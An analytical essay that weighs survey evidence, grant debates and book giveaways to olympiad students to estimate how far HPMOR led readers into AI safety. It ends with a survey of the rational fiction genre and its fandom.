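Survey respondents also rated 34 organisations, authors, groups and forums by how much each had helped them do good. For one measure, Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and deducted the same amounts for equivalent levels of hindrance. It gave more weight to answers from people whose careers its advisers thought more valuable. Other measures counted what respondents named as most important, with or without seeing the list.

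Yudkowsky's works were in the top group across several measures, along with the works of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and local and university groups. LessWrong and CFAR were in a second group, which did as well on some measures and worse on others. Nothing received more than 10% of the total points.

This ranking is impressive for one author, but the category combines the Sequences with Yudkowsky's other writing. Someone who had read all the essays but not HPMOR would have raised his score as much as a fan of the story. The ranking is therefore good evidence that his writing mattered to these people, but only weak evidence that the fiction did.

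Rose classed ten of the 34 sources as rationalist. On average, respondents more often disliked these sources than the others and more often said they had been a hindrance, though there were exceptions. Reports of harm were rare overall, and some of the controversial sources still had a large positive score. But the invitation list included only people who had stayed, so the survey would have missed anyone whom the rationalists had put off completely.

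### The EA Surveys

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which has far more respondents. It asks them where they first heard of effective altruism, not what brought them to AI safety, and HPMOR has not been one of the standard answers.

In 2019, 9.6% of the 2,137 people who answered chose LessWrong. Of these, 58 added details, and 24% of those (about 14 people) mentioned HPMOR. If the others who chose LessWrong were similar, the story accounted for about 2.3% of all respondents (9.6% × 24%), or about 49 people. Some people who chose "book" may also have meant HPMOR.

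Sleegers and Moss report in *EA Survey 2022* that people mentioned HPMOR more than any other book except William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and Singer's. Unlike HPMOR, those books argue directly that readers should do more good. In 2024, however, only about five of the 111 people who named a book named HPMOR, while 33 named *Doing Good Better*. More people mentioned HPMOR after choosing LessWrong, but LessWrong's share had fallen from 39% in 2014 to less than 10%.

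These overall figures probably understate the story's importance for AI safety. In 2018, 26% of respondents who favoured work on AI and the long-term future had come through LessWrong, compared with 12% of all respondents. This may be partly because people already interested in AI were more likely to find LessWrong.

The results also depend on where the organisers advertise the survey. In 2024, 8.4% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten. When the analysts left out everyone who had reached the survey through that blog, the figure fell to 4.6%. And the survey misses people who are no longer involved in effective altruism, so Sleegers and Moss warn that differences between earlier and later joiners may reflect who dropped out.

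A survey of AI safety researchers would be more useful than either of these. No large one seems to have included a question mentioning HPMOR by name, even in the past two years, when the field has been much bigger than in 2020.

### What people say about themselves

The best-known testimony is second-hand. Alexander reports that MIT students privately credit the story but in public say something about their adviser. This is fairly believable, because people rarely make up an embarrassing reason. But he doesn't say how many students told him this, and they may have been more willing to say it to a famous rationalist blogger than to anyone else.

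He would also expect to meet such people at MIT. About 7% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had been undergraduates there, which is about twice the rate for Oxford or Cambridge after adjusting for the number of undergraduates at each. The story could be part of the reason, but so could MIT's concentration of students who like mathematics and computers.

Alexander estimates that HPMOR "probably bought Eliezer a few billion dollars in free labor", valuing researchers at what the big AI companies pay. He is half joking, but 300 researchers working for ten years at $1 million a year would come to $3 billion. That total counts all their work as due to the story. If nine out of ten would have entered the field anyway, the story's contribution falls to $300 million, before subtracting the work of anyone it put off.

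Researchers' own accounts can be just as hard to interpret. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said on the Manifold podcast that he became interested in AI in high school, when he was reading about it online, "less wrong, that kind of thing". A survey would count him under LessWrong, whether or not he had read HPMOR.

Another novel can have a similar effect at an earlier age. In *Interview with Nate Soares*, Raskin asked MIRI's president about *Ender's Game*, Orson Scott Card's novel about a gifted boy at a military school in space. Soares thought he had read it at 11, which he remembered as Ender's age in the book, and said it had influenced him by showing children that age with initiative and skills. HPMOR also has a brilliant 11-year-old whom adults underestimate. Someone who read both would struggle to say 15 years later how much each had mattered.

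Open Philanthropy's respondents had the same difficulty. When asked to name about four things that had most increased the good they could do, they gave 867 answers, including conversations, medical school and a generally altruistic outlook. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth of them had named one organisation, author or forum as a top factor, then ranked a different one above it once they saw the list.

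### Readers who went to build AI

Some of Yudkowsky's readers went to companies that build advanced AI, and *Book Review: 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (Transformer, 2025) argues strongly that he sped up the technology he was warning about. Greg Brockman was an avid reader of Yudkowsky's work before co-founding OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, was an early follower of the movement Yudkowsky helped start. Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that Yudkowsky has "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. According to The Spectator, Altman also credited him with a critical part in the founding of OpenAI.

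A warning that AI could end the world could lead some readers to build it, because the warning also implies that AI could be the most powerful invention ever. An ambitious reader might believe in the power but doubt the danger. Or they might believe in both and decide that a careful person had better build it before a careless one does. HPMOR could encourage that decision, since heroic responsibility means not leaving an important problem to others.

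The evidence for the story's influence is much weaker than the evidence for Yudkowsky's influence in general. Thiel's investment came through a personal introduction, and according to the review, Brockman read Yudkowsky's "work", which could mean the essays. Altman's remark was also a jab at a critic of his company. Neural networks improved dramatically from 2012, and large companies would probably have invested heavily in them whatever Yudkowsky had written. He may still have brought the race forward by a year or two, or influenced who was leading it. But anyone who accepts the students' private admissions as evidence that HPMOR helped AI safety should also take seriously the founders' testimony, which is the same kind of evidence.

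Open Philanthropy's survey included OpenAI employees, whose careers Open Philanthropy's advisers tended to rate as especially valuable. Many of these employees said that working at OpenAI had increased the good they could do. A critic who thinks OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would count some of the survey's successes as failures.

### How different causes can give the same survey

None of these surveys measures the story's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what its readers did and what they would have done without it. To see why, suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 teenagers who are good at mathematics read HPMOR. Years later, 40 of the readers and 80 of the other 8,000 work on AI safety. All 40 readers truthfully say that the story first introduced them to the subject.

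In one version, readers and non-readers were alike to begin with. Each teenager had a 1% chance of going into AI safety, and reading the story raised it to 2%. Of the 2,000 readers, 40 went into the field, but 20 would have done so without the story. The story therefore added 20 people, half the number who named it.

In another version, the story has no effect, and the link between reading it and working in AI safety is purely a selection effect. Of the 10,000 teenagers, 2,400 love abstract arguments, and 5% of these end up in AI safety whatever they read. None of the others do. The same taste makes them more likely to enjoy HPMOR, so 800 of the 2,400 read it, along with 1,200 of the other 7,600. That gives 40 researchers who read the story (5% of 800) and 80 who didn't (5% of 1,600).

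The story could even have reduced the number of people who entered AI safety. Perhaps 60 of its readers were so well suited to the field that they would have entered it without the story, but Harry's manner or the fans' behaviour put off 20 of them.

| | Real effect | Pure selection | Some readers put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who read the story | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Researchers who didn't | 80 | 80 | 80 |
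| Share naming HPMOR | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Researchers if the story had never existed | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| People added by the story | 20 | 0 | −20 |

A survey of the 120 researchers would produce the same result in each case, even if the respondents were more honest. Surveying all 10,000 would show that readers were twice as likely as the others to enter the field, but not why.

Open Philanthropy tried to assess the counterfactual by asking people to compare themselves with siblings or classmates of similar ability, and to say whether something else would have had a similar effect. These questions are sensible, but a researcher who discovered the field through HPMOR at 16 can only guess what they would have found at 18 without it.

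Many readers were already inclined towards the subject, but the story probably changed what some of them did next. It could have mattered much more to a teenager who knew nobody interested in AI than to someone whose friends were already on LessWrong.

### A study that would separate them

A randomised trial, like one that tested whether HPMOR improves reasoning, could test whether the story leads people into AI safety. Researchers might give it to half of several thousand applicants to mathematics camps and another novel to the rest, then check ten years later how many in each group work in AI safety. They would have to compare everyone in each group, including people who never opened the book, to avoid a selection effect. Giveaways to olympiad students would suit such a trial if the organisers drew lots for the copies.

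The main obstacle is size. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that go into AI safety. If the story raised the share from 1% to 2%, and everyone who got a copy read it, each group would need about 2,300 people. If only a quarter of them read it, the share would rise to 1.25%, and each group would need about 28,000. The starting share is probably well below 1%, even among teenagers who are good at mathematics, so the groups would need to be larger still.

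A smaller study could look at earlier steps, such as whether people read the Sequences, took a course on AI safety or applied to a research programme within two years. It would be much cheaper, and if it clearly found no difference, that would count against the larger claims for HPMOR. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because the people who took those steps early might have taken them later anyway.

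## What came of giving printed copies to olympiad students?

Two separate projects have tried to give HPMOR to the winners of school mathematics and science competitions. In 2019 a fund close to effective altruism recommended a grant to buy copies for mathematics olympiad contestants. The Russian activist Mikhail Samin had printed a translation with fans' money, and he later sent some of the copies to Russian olympiad winners. People confuse the two projects, and when Samin asked for help on the EA Forum in January 2025, one commenter scolded him for wasting the 2019 grant, which he had never received.

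### The 2019 grant

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and gives them to projects that might improve the far future, many of them about AI. In its first round of 2019 it recommended grants worth $923,150, including $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin, who was working with the group EA Russia. He wanted to give copies of HPMOR as prizes at two competitions for secondary-school pupils, the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in St Petersburg. The organisers of both had told him they would hand out the books.

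Yagudin planned for about 200 sets at EGMO and 450 at the IMO, at $43 a set. He called this an upper limit because he didn't yet know the price of printing on demand. He expected to pay $34 to $40 for each EGMO set and less for each IMO set. Each set had four hardback volumes, with about 2,000 pages in total. The fund described all 650 recipients as "medalists", which can't be right, because at most half of IMO contestants win a medal.

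Oliver Habryka, the fund member who argued for the grant, also led the team that runs LessWrong. He relied on his own observations to claim that the story is good for its readers, and argued at greater length for giving it to olympiad contestants. Olympiads select strongly for intelligence, he wrote, and to some extent for conscientiousness and creativity. Most contestants haven't yet chosen a university, so a new idea can still change what they do with their lives. In support, a commenter cited the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, who found that IMO gold medallists are 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten American departments. That finding shows how talented the medallists are, but not whether a novel would influence them.

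Habryka said that he knew little about Yagudin's team, which he called the weakest part of the case. He didn't know Yagudin, and nobody had strongly vouched for him. Habryka was reassured because he understood that the team was coordinating with two experienced groups, including the people behind the Russian edition. Samin has since said that this was false and that the grant surprised him. Yagudin may have talked to another volunteer on the Russian edition. If he hadn't, Habryka recommended the grant partly because of coordination that wasn't happening.

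### Was it worth $28,000?

One EA Forum user objected at length that effective altruists claim to choose the best causes by evidence and careful analysis, and that neither was visible here. The user argued that if Yagudin wanted to interest students in effective altruism, he could have given them cheaper books about it or sent them a free link to a talk by Peter Singer. The user also thought that olympiad students were the teenagers who least needed to be taught to reason, if that was his aim.

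Ben Pace, who defended the grant, disagreed about the teenagers. At Oxford he had known students who could calculate very well but couldn't apply the mathematics or explain what they had done. He thought HPMOR helps some people think clearly about important questions, and that the grant was one of the safest bets in the round. Olympiad problems do give little practice in choosing what to work on, because someone else has chosen the problem and knows it has a solution. But Pace's argument also depends on HPMOR teaching the missing skill, which nobody has tested.

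The defenders had a better answer about the cheaper books. Some of the olympiad organisers had read HPMOR and liked it, but Yagudin didn't think they would have accepted a book about effective altruism as a prize, so the realistic alternative was no book. The fund might still have done more good by spending the $28,000 on something else.

Open Philanthropy used a $150,000 standard to choose people for its 2020 survey. If adding one such person to the field is worth that much, the grant would pay for itself if it had a 19% chance of doing so ($28,000 ÷ $150,000), or if about one recipient in 3,500 entered the field because of the book. This seems achievable, but the standard comes from a funder that already thought such careers extremely valuable, and this rough calculation ignores anyone the book might put off.

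Several commenters worried that people who think HPMOR is badly written, or who dislike fan fiction in general, might think less of effective altruism after receiving four volumes of it. Habryka expected little damage, since the books would carry no obvious link to the movement and many olympiad contestants already knew the story. He may have been right, but the free copies would also do less good if many contestants already knew it.

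People also argued about the size of the set. One person guessed that it would weigh two kilograms and said it would be a nuisance to receive one unasked. Others suggested handing out only the first 17 chapters, as CFAR had reportedly done at its workshops, or dividing the story into six volumes so that the first looked less daunting. Habryka preferred the full set. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people, and thought perhaps one of them would have read the story from a link or a few sample chapters. He had had less success with the short booklets. But he presumably lent the full set to people who already seemed interested, which biases the comparison somewhat in its favor.

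### What reached the students

At Yagudin's prices, EGMO would have used only $6,800 to $8,000 of the grant. Most of the rest was for the 2020 IMO in St Petersburg. Because of the pandemic, the organisers held it remotely that September, with contestants sitting the papers in their own countries, so there was no gathering at which to hand out 450 sets of books. Samin, who remembered the competition as cancelled, said that Yagudin should have returned most of the grant.

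It is unclear whether he did, or how many students in Kyiv got a set. The fund had published the grant as a recommendation, which still had to pass checks by the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for paying it. Habryka had said he wanted to see how the grant turned out before he paid for books at other competitions. Nobody seems to have followed up with the recipients, and Samin doubted that Yagudin had any way to contact them. The grant led to a good debate about whether to give away the book, but it produced almost no evidence about the effects of doing so.

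### The Russian edition

Samin's project was much bigger. He describes his 2018 campaign as the most funded in Russian crowdfunding history, and it paid for 21,000 sets of three hardback volumes. About 11,000 sets went to backers. Copyright prevented him from selling the rest, and he had promised to spend at least as much as the campaign raised on printing and shipping books, including to libraries and for educational purposes.

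He began sending sets to olympiad winners in December 2022. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, he reported that 400 had gone out within a few weeks. He said he was hurrying because a new Russian law restricted mentions of LGBTQ people in books, and he wasn't sure whether HPMOR broke it. He also hoped that the Yandex School of Data Analysis, a leading place to study machine learning in Russia, would give hundreds of sets to students who finished a course and shared their email addresses. Some of those students might later be in a position to help prevent an AI arms race started by Russia.

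Readers of the EA Forum version of *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* suggested other recipients. One proposed sending 20 sets to each local effective altruism group, or setting up a stall at a Harry Potter convention, where people would have less influence on world affairs than mathematical prodigies but would be much more likely to read the book. The same reader wondered whether today's school-leavers still read Harry Potter. If they don't, that could be a problem for HPMOR, since so much of it depends on knowing Rowling's version.

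By January 2025 Samin had sent sets to more than 1,500 current and former students who had won Russian or international olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology or chemistry. They included over 60 medallists from the IMO and its computer science equivalent, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The winners had asked for their copies, usually after seeing recommendations from science communicators and literary critics. Many also ordered Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which is about AI risk, or Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, about threats to humanity's survival. By then, another 2,126 sets had gone to libraries that asked for them.

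That makes the Russian giveaway a different kind of experiment from Yagudin's. Someone who fills in a form to get a book is far more likely to read it than someone who receives it with a medal, but is also more likely to have been interested already. Some recipients had read the story before they ordered it. One commenter on *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* worried that olympiads miss some students, such as clever children in remote places who can't easily travel to a regional competition. The commenter was relying on how olympiads worked about 35 years earlier, and someone replied that the organisers now pay for regional winners to travel to the national round.

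According to the thread *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, delivery cost only about $5 a set, though Samin and his colleagues had used up the crowdfunded money and spent about 2.2 million roubles of their own on sending books and buying the other titles. The backers had already paid for the printing, so sending 1,500 sets cost roughly $7,500. By Open Philanthropy's $150,000 standard, that would be worthwhile if one recipient in 30,000 went into the field as a result.

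### Nobody followed up

Samin started the January 2025 discussion because he thought he was wasting an opportunity. He could email all 1,500 winners, but neither he nor any other Russian-speaking effective altruist he knew had time to do anything with them. The only follow-up had been an email telling some recipients who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship and summer programme for talented teenagers. A couple of them became fellows.

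Samin wanted a Russian-speaking researcher to go through the IMO and IOI medallists by hand, send the most promising a short explanation of AI risk, and offer them a call. He thought this would be a slightly better use of most such researchers' time than their technical work. He couldn't easily meet recipients in Russia himself, because he expects the authorities would imprison him if he went back. In May 2026 he was still asking for ideas about what to do with these readers and with 5,500 leftover sets, down from about 6,000 sixteen months earlier.

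A Russian teenager who finishes the third volume and knows nobody in the field has to find the Sequences, and people to discuss them with, without help and possibly in a second language. Still, a novel may change what someone does even with no follow-up.

### What the recipients thought of it

On 1 May 2026, Samin published the first figures on the winners' opinions in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*. More than half of the people who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. Samin had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to turn the project's data into a web page, and he warned that Claude might have made mistakes in some details other than the data.

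The post doesn't give the number of people who rated the story. If 300 of 1,500 recipients answered and 160 of them chose 10, more than half of the answers would be 10s, but they would come from only 11% of recipients. Those who didn't answer might have disliked the books or never opened them. Even with a high response rate, the ratings would come from people who had asked for the story. They are good evidence that many clever Russian teenagers love it, but much weaker evidence about whether any of them now think differently about AI. Finding that out would require asking what they have done since.

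Two IMO medallists in the 2025 discussion disagreed about Samin's plan. One thought olympiad medallists weren't an especially useful audience, and saw no value in sending the story to people who might work on alignment. The other had got into AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier, and found the plan extremely reasonable. The second medallist is an example of the effect Samin hopes for, but must have read the story around 2015, long before Samin sent any copies to olympiad winners.

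Samin went much further, saying that, from what he had seen, "approximately everyone" of Russian origin who now works on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR. He mentioned an IOI gold medallist who had contacted him a few days earlier and was working through ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers. He thought the story influences such people mainly by making them act on the wish to save the world, and less through its hints about AI.

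He is well placed to know these people, but also likely to have a distorted view of them. He ran the best-known HPMOR project in Russia, so researchers who love the story have a reason to contact him, and those who came to the field another way may never mention it. The claim would be easy to check, because there can't be many AI safety researchers of Russian origin and someone could ask them all.

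The claim could still be closer to the truth than a similar one about Americans would be. A Russian teenager who likes abstract arguments but reads little English has had fewer chances to come across AI risk than an American one, so HPMOR may have made a bigger difference in Russia. The story is also unusually famous there. Samin reported that the country's largest broker had celebrated the New Year by advertising it and quoting Yudkowsky. If so, even Russian machine learning researchers who never work on AI safety may know the story, and Samin thinks this will make it easier to persuade some of them not to build something dangerous.

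### Camps for gifted students

Habryka preferred mathematics olympiads to other competitions partly because inspired readers could go on to SPARC or ESPR. SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, teaches reasoning to mathematically gifted secondary-school students, and ESPR is a similar European programme. Yagudin planned to include a leaflet about them with the books. SPARC was also giving books like HPMOR to such students, so a student could also discover the book through the camp.

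Habryka was optimistic about giving HPMOR to other olympiad students because he had taken part in SPARC events and was impressed by how much the students helped one another and wanted to improve the world. But a camp selects from students who want to spend part of the summer learning to reason, and the average IMO contestant may care more about mathematics or winning.

The camps also make it harder to say what the book achieved. A student might get HPMOR as a prize, go to ESPR because of the leaflet, make friends there who worry about AI, and take a job in the field eight years later. The book was necessary if the student would never have heard of ESPR otherwise. But if a teammate was already planning to recommend the camp, the student could have ended up in the same job without the book. The Atlas fellows among Samin's recipients are a similar case, since they could have learned about the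 fellowship from his email without getting a book.

### Is it right to try this with teenagers?

Habryka considered the recipients' age before he recommended the grant. He wrote that an adult who tries to change the course of a minor's life should respect the minor's autonomy and avoid social pressure that the minor may not have learned to cope with. He expected the olympiad organisers to handle this, since they have long experience of looking after young people. When the critic asked why Yagudin wasn't giving out books about effective altruism, Habryka answered that it would be "actively bad" to try to persuade secondary-school students to join the community. He wanted to help them think better and think about the long-term future, and to give them a chance to meet others with similar interests. Another supporter said it would be equally good if the students reasoned independently and concluded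 that effective altruism had major flaws.

The distinction between teaching teenagers to think and recruiting them is reasonable, but not everyone involved made it. Yagudin's application presented the books as a way for effective altruists or rationalists to "establish initial contact" with 650 gifted students. He told the critic that he shared the concern that HPMOR had too little to do with effective altruism, and that he hoped the leaflet and the camps would make up for it. Yudkowsky had written in 2015 that the story was a good way to recruit olympiad contestants to work on alignment. Habryka may not have wanted to recruit anyone, but he recommended funding a plan that others saw partly as recruitment.

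I would be more worried about how openly they did it.

Universities and trading firms also try to attract olympiad medallists, but they normally put their names on the prize. Yagudin hadn't approached the organisers as an effective altruist, because he was mindful of the risk to the movement's reputation. Organisers who had read HPMOR knew what they were handing out, but not necessarily who was behind the gift or why. A parent could reasonably want to know that a prize came from people who hoped to interest their child in risks to human survival. A short note inside the cover, naming the donor and the reason for the gift, would have mostly answered this objection. One commenter instead thought the fund should make such grants privately or not at all.

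Another commenter favoured printed copies because a gift creates a feeling of reciprocity, which should encourage the student to read it. Giving away novels is an old way to spread ideas, and Ayn Rand's admirers have done it in schools on a far larger scale. A book puts much less pressure on a teenager than a camp full of enthusiastic new friends, because the reader can stop at any page without anyone noticing. The drawback is that nobody will notice if a conscientious 16-year-old takes heroic responsibility literally and starts to feel guilty about every problem in the world, whereas a sensible member of staff at a camp could talk to them about it.

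Samin's recipients had asked for the book, and many had left school by 2025, so he had less reason to worry about their age. But they had asked for a novel, sometimes with a book about AI risk, not for a call about their careers. He wrote that it could be very valuable to "alignment-pill" them, slang for convincing them that alignment matters, which suggests that he would not be neutral. An adult can easily ignore an email that explains who sent it and why. For the recipients still at school, Habryka's approach would mean going through their teachers or the olympiad organisers first.

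## What is rational fiction, and who reads it?

HPMOR is the best-known work of rational fiction, a genre in which characters solve their problems by thinking and the world follows consistent rules. Many other writers have written in the genre since 2010, mostly free online serials and fan fiction. There is little sign that these later stories have also drawn readers towards LessWrong and AI safety, as they should have if the genre itself has this effect.

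### What counts as rational fiction

The genre's main forum is r/rational, a section of the discussion site Reddit. Fanlore's *Rational Fic* gives the forum's definition, which has five parts:

- Intelligent characters solve problems by using their knowledge and resources creatively.
- Readers can see the goals and motives behind the characters' decisions.
- The climax offers an intelligent solution to the story's problems.
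- The story concentrates on how characters think, or on their attempts to reason better.
- The world has known rules and keeps to them.

Rationalist fiction is a subcategory of rational fiction, and only it has to meet the criterion about how characters think. HPMOR belongs to it because Harry explains methods that readers could try. A story about a bank robbery could be rational fiction if the robbers and the police both had sensible plans, even if nobody in it mentioned a cognitive bias. Fans don't always distinguish the two terms, and according to Fanlore, many of them think the whole genre should teach readers to think.

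*The Metropolitan Man* (2014), by Alexander Wales, qualifies as rational fiction. It retells Superman from the point of view of his enemy Lex Luthor, who has good reason to fear a nearly all-powerful alien. In the LessWrong thread *rationalfiction.io*, a reader who was apparently defending this story said that Luthor reacts as a sensible person would: he notices that Superman is impossible under known physics, then asks what must really be going on. Another reader in the thread thought that *Friendship Is Optimal*, a My Little Pony story about an AI, didn't quite fit, because its consequences follow logically from its premise but it lacks the genre's other characteristics.

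Fans often disagree about such cases. One reader's list, *Fiction I have liked*, recommends most of Sam Hughes's work but leaves out his serial *Ra* as "very irrationalfic", while BookWyrm's *Rational fiction* recommends "basically anything" by Hughes. A fan in *Rationalist fiction discussion*, a thread on the forum Sufficient Velocity, gave the plausible explanation that people wanted more of what they had enjoyed in HPMOR, but they had enjoyed different things, so the genre is a "fuzzy set".

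Some critics object that the definition covers any well-made story, since believable characters and a consistent world are always desirable. They have a point, because fans also count novels such as Andy Weir's *The Martian*, about an astronaut trying to survive alone on Mars, as rational fiction. The definition is more useful for explaining what these readers look for than for deciding which books qualify.

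### Yudkowsky's own models

Yudkowsky was using the name before he wrote HPMOR. In *Rationalist Fiction* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a LessWrong post of 19 March, he asked other users for novels that met three tests. The hero's skill must come from techniques that other people in the story also learn. The author must tell readers what some of those techniques are. Readers must also see the hero use them at the time, instead of hearing a triumphant explanation afterwards.

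Yudkowsky knew of only two authors who passed. One was Marc Stiegler, for *David's Sling*. The other was A. E. van Vogt, whose novel *The World of Null-A* has a hero trained in General Semantics, Alfred Korzybski's system for thinking more carefully about words and things. Yudkowsky first met the phrase "the map is not the territory" in van Vogt's books, and he wrote that they had affected his mind in ways he didn't realise until years later. So a year before he began his own novel, he had some personal reason to believe that fiction could change how people think.

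Yudkowsky thought Sherlock Holmes failed as rationalist fiction because Holmes is a "mutant superhero" who magically finds the right clues, so readers can't learn to do the same. A commenter on *Rationalist Fiction* defended the stories, arguing that Holmes typically starts by astonishing his client with a deduction and explaining it, which gives readers a pattern they can use to solve the main mystery before he does. That would make the stories decent training in attention to detail, though Holmes is still far more certain of his conclusions than his clues justify.

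Yudkowsky's tests are stricter than r/rational's definition and make the genre look much more suitable for recruitment. A reader who learns a named technique from a novel may want to know where it came from, but enjoying a clever plan gives them no particular reason to look anything up.

### The stories that followed

HPMOR gave other writers a popular model, and many of them also chose fan fiction. *Luminosity*, by the LessWrong user Alicorn, came out within months of HPMOR and had a discussion thread on the site by August 2010. It retells the vampire romance *Twilight* with a heroine who carefully studies her own mind. When Yudkowsky was at about chapter 22 of HPMOR, Alicorn gave him a piece of fan art and asked to appear in the story as "a unicorn, or a unicorn's horn". He warned her that it would take a really long time, and the unicorn appeared in the chapters he published in December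 2013.

*Rationalising Death*, an imitation of HPMOR, reworks *Death Note*, a Japanese manga about a student who can kill people by writing down their names. In his November 2013 notes on HPMOR, Yudkowsky said he quite liked the story but found it creepy, because the murderous hero was at some points "literally quoting my own thoughts".

A few writers drew directly on LessWrong. In 2012 a long-time reader of the site wrote a draft novel called *Judge on a Boat*, about a trainee judge on a lifeboat. The writer meant it to be about moral philosophy but used LessWrong as an "ideas pump", and it turned out to be more about rationality. A newcomer who had discovered rationality through HPMOR a couple of months earlier replied that it was just as satisfying. Stories like this can give new members more to read, whether or not they attract outsiders.

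Other fans continued HPMOR itself. The most prominent continuation, by a writer who signs as Alexander D, is *Significant Digits*. Yudkowsky may also add to the ending, since his 2025 interview with Gretta included news of more than one epilogue.

The genre's biggest successes have been original serials. Domagoj Kurmaić's *Mother of Learning* (2011 to 2020) is about a young mage who keeps reliving the same month and uses the repetitions to study and to find out who is behind an attack on his city. Wales's *Worth the Candle* follows a grieving teenager who ends up in a world made up of the role-playing games he used to run for his friends. Neither story requires an interest in LessWrong, and both found large audiences outside it.

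### Why the same people read Worm and Unsong

*Worm* is a superhero serial by the Canadian writer John C. McCrae, who writes as Wildbow. Its heroine, Taylor, is a bullied teenager who can control insects. She joins a gang of villains, planning to turn them in, but then becomes friends with them. Pâquet (2019), in *The fan-networked capital of self-published web serials*, gives its length as 1.6 million words. McCrae published instalments twice a week between June 2011 and November 2013.

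Yudkowsky recommended *Worm* that November to readers suffering from "HPMOR withdrawal". He praised McCrae for characters who use their powers intelligently and geniuses who behave like geniuses. He also liked that people with unusual information or foresight matter more in the story than people who can fly and hit things. Fistful of Wits' *Worm, a superb story about supers* (2013) shows that the recommendation won over a reader within days. The blogger went looking for a new HPMOR chapter, found Yudkowsky's note instead, and was soon calling *Worm* "the new drug in town".

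It is hard to say how many others did the same. According to Pâquet, McCrae's site had about 208,000 views in June 2013 and 1.39 million in November. But *Worm* also ended that November, which would have brought in readers who had been waiting for a finished story. The site still had about 694,000 views in June 2018, half the November 2013 record, so by then *Worm* didn't depend on Yudkowsky's notes.

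Scott Alexander serialised *Unsong* from 2016 to 2017, and it shares readers with HPMOR mostly because he wrote it. In its world the Bible's account of the heavens is correct, and companies own the rights to the secret names of God. The rules are elaborate and Alexander takes them seriously, which r/rational's readers like. But the story's running joke is that nothing is ever a coincidence, an assumption that would badly mislead a scientist.

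### What LessWrong users had read by 2016

The 2016 LessWrong survey, which also tried to reach people who had drifted away from the site, asked about a long list of stories. About 1,700 to 1,800 people answered for each one. These are some of the results:

| Story | Read all of it | Gave up | Never heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ender's Game* | 67% | 2% | 7% |
| HPMOR | 62% | 13% | 5% |
| *Three Worlds Collide* | 51% | 2% | 28% |
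| *Worm* | 29% | 11% | 26% |
| *Ra* | 16% | 5% | 56% |
| *Significant Digits* | 7% | 5% | 62% |
| *The World of Null-A* | 5% | 1% | 67% |

*Three Worlds Collide* is a short science fiction story that Yudkowsky published on Overcoming Bias in early 2009, shortly before LessWrong opened. The list also included an invented story to catch people who said they had read everything. Only six people claimed to have read it, so the answers are probably honest.

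*Worm* had a high completion rate for its length. Of the respondents who had either finished it or given up, 73% had finished, compared with 83% for HPMOR, which is less than half as long. But only 501 respondents had finished *Worm*, while 1,103 had finished HPMOR, so even inside the community, most people who had finished HPMOR hadn't finished the genre's most famous original serial. Van Vogt, who had influenced Yudkowsky so much, was almost unknown to them.

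The list left out *Luminosity*, *The Metropolitan Man*, *Mother of Learning* and *Unsong*. The survey's organiser omitted *Unsong* because it was new and Alexander presumably had his own readership figures. More importantly, the survey covered what people in the community read, so its results can't show how many readers of these stories belong to the community. No well-known survey has asked r/rational's members about their views on AI.

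### The fandom in 2026

The fandom still has a forum, podcasts and plenty of recommendation lists, but it seems to have passed its peak. In the LessWrong thread *What are the best ways to publish rational fiction nowadays?*, from late 2025 or early 2026, a writer with two novels to publish could find no recent discussion of the question. One reply compared the genre to the Western after *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, arguing that a few very productive writers had covered its main ideas so thoroughly that little was left to say.

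The same thread gives a rough idea of how active r/rational is. An author who had written a serial about as long as the seven Harry Potter books said that announcing a new story there brings a few hundred people to the first chapter and at least a handful of comments. The author thought the forum had many more subscribers than its regular posts suggested, and that they were "starved for content" and sometimes too kind to weak stories. Another writer gave up after posting chapters there for about a month without a single comment. Readers had recently upvoted even some books that were clearly mostly AI-written, though others complained.

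Subscriber numbers would be a poor guide to readership, since people seldom bother to leave a Reddit forum they have stopped reading. Other counts are small. Goodreads has a list of 183 rational fiction books, with HPMOR at the top, but only 289 people have voted on the list. *Rational Fiction*, a separate forum inspired by r/rational, had 61 readers in early 2025. The archive rationalfiction.io opened in 2015 and was gone by 2020. Fans also talk on Discord, a chat service, where outsiders can't easily follow them.

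New readers can find stories through a spreadsheet compiled by members of r/rational, which a user shared in the EA Forum thread *Recommendations for EA themed sci fi and fantasy*. Podcasts help new readers too. On Rationally Writing, Wales and another serial writer, Daystar Eld, discuss how to write stories that make sense. Eld's serial, *Pokémon: The Origin of Species*, brings explicit lessons in reasoning to the world of the Pokémon games. This part of the fandom has close ties to the rationalist community. The hosts recorded one episode before an audience at LessOnline, a gathering for rationalist bloggers and their readers, and an episode on *Animorphs: The Reckoning* featured its author, Duncan Sabien, who used to teach at CFAR.

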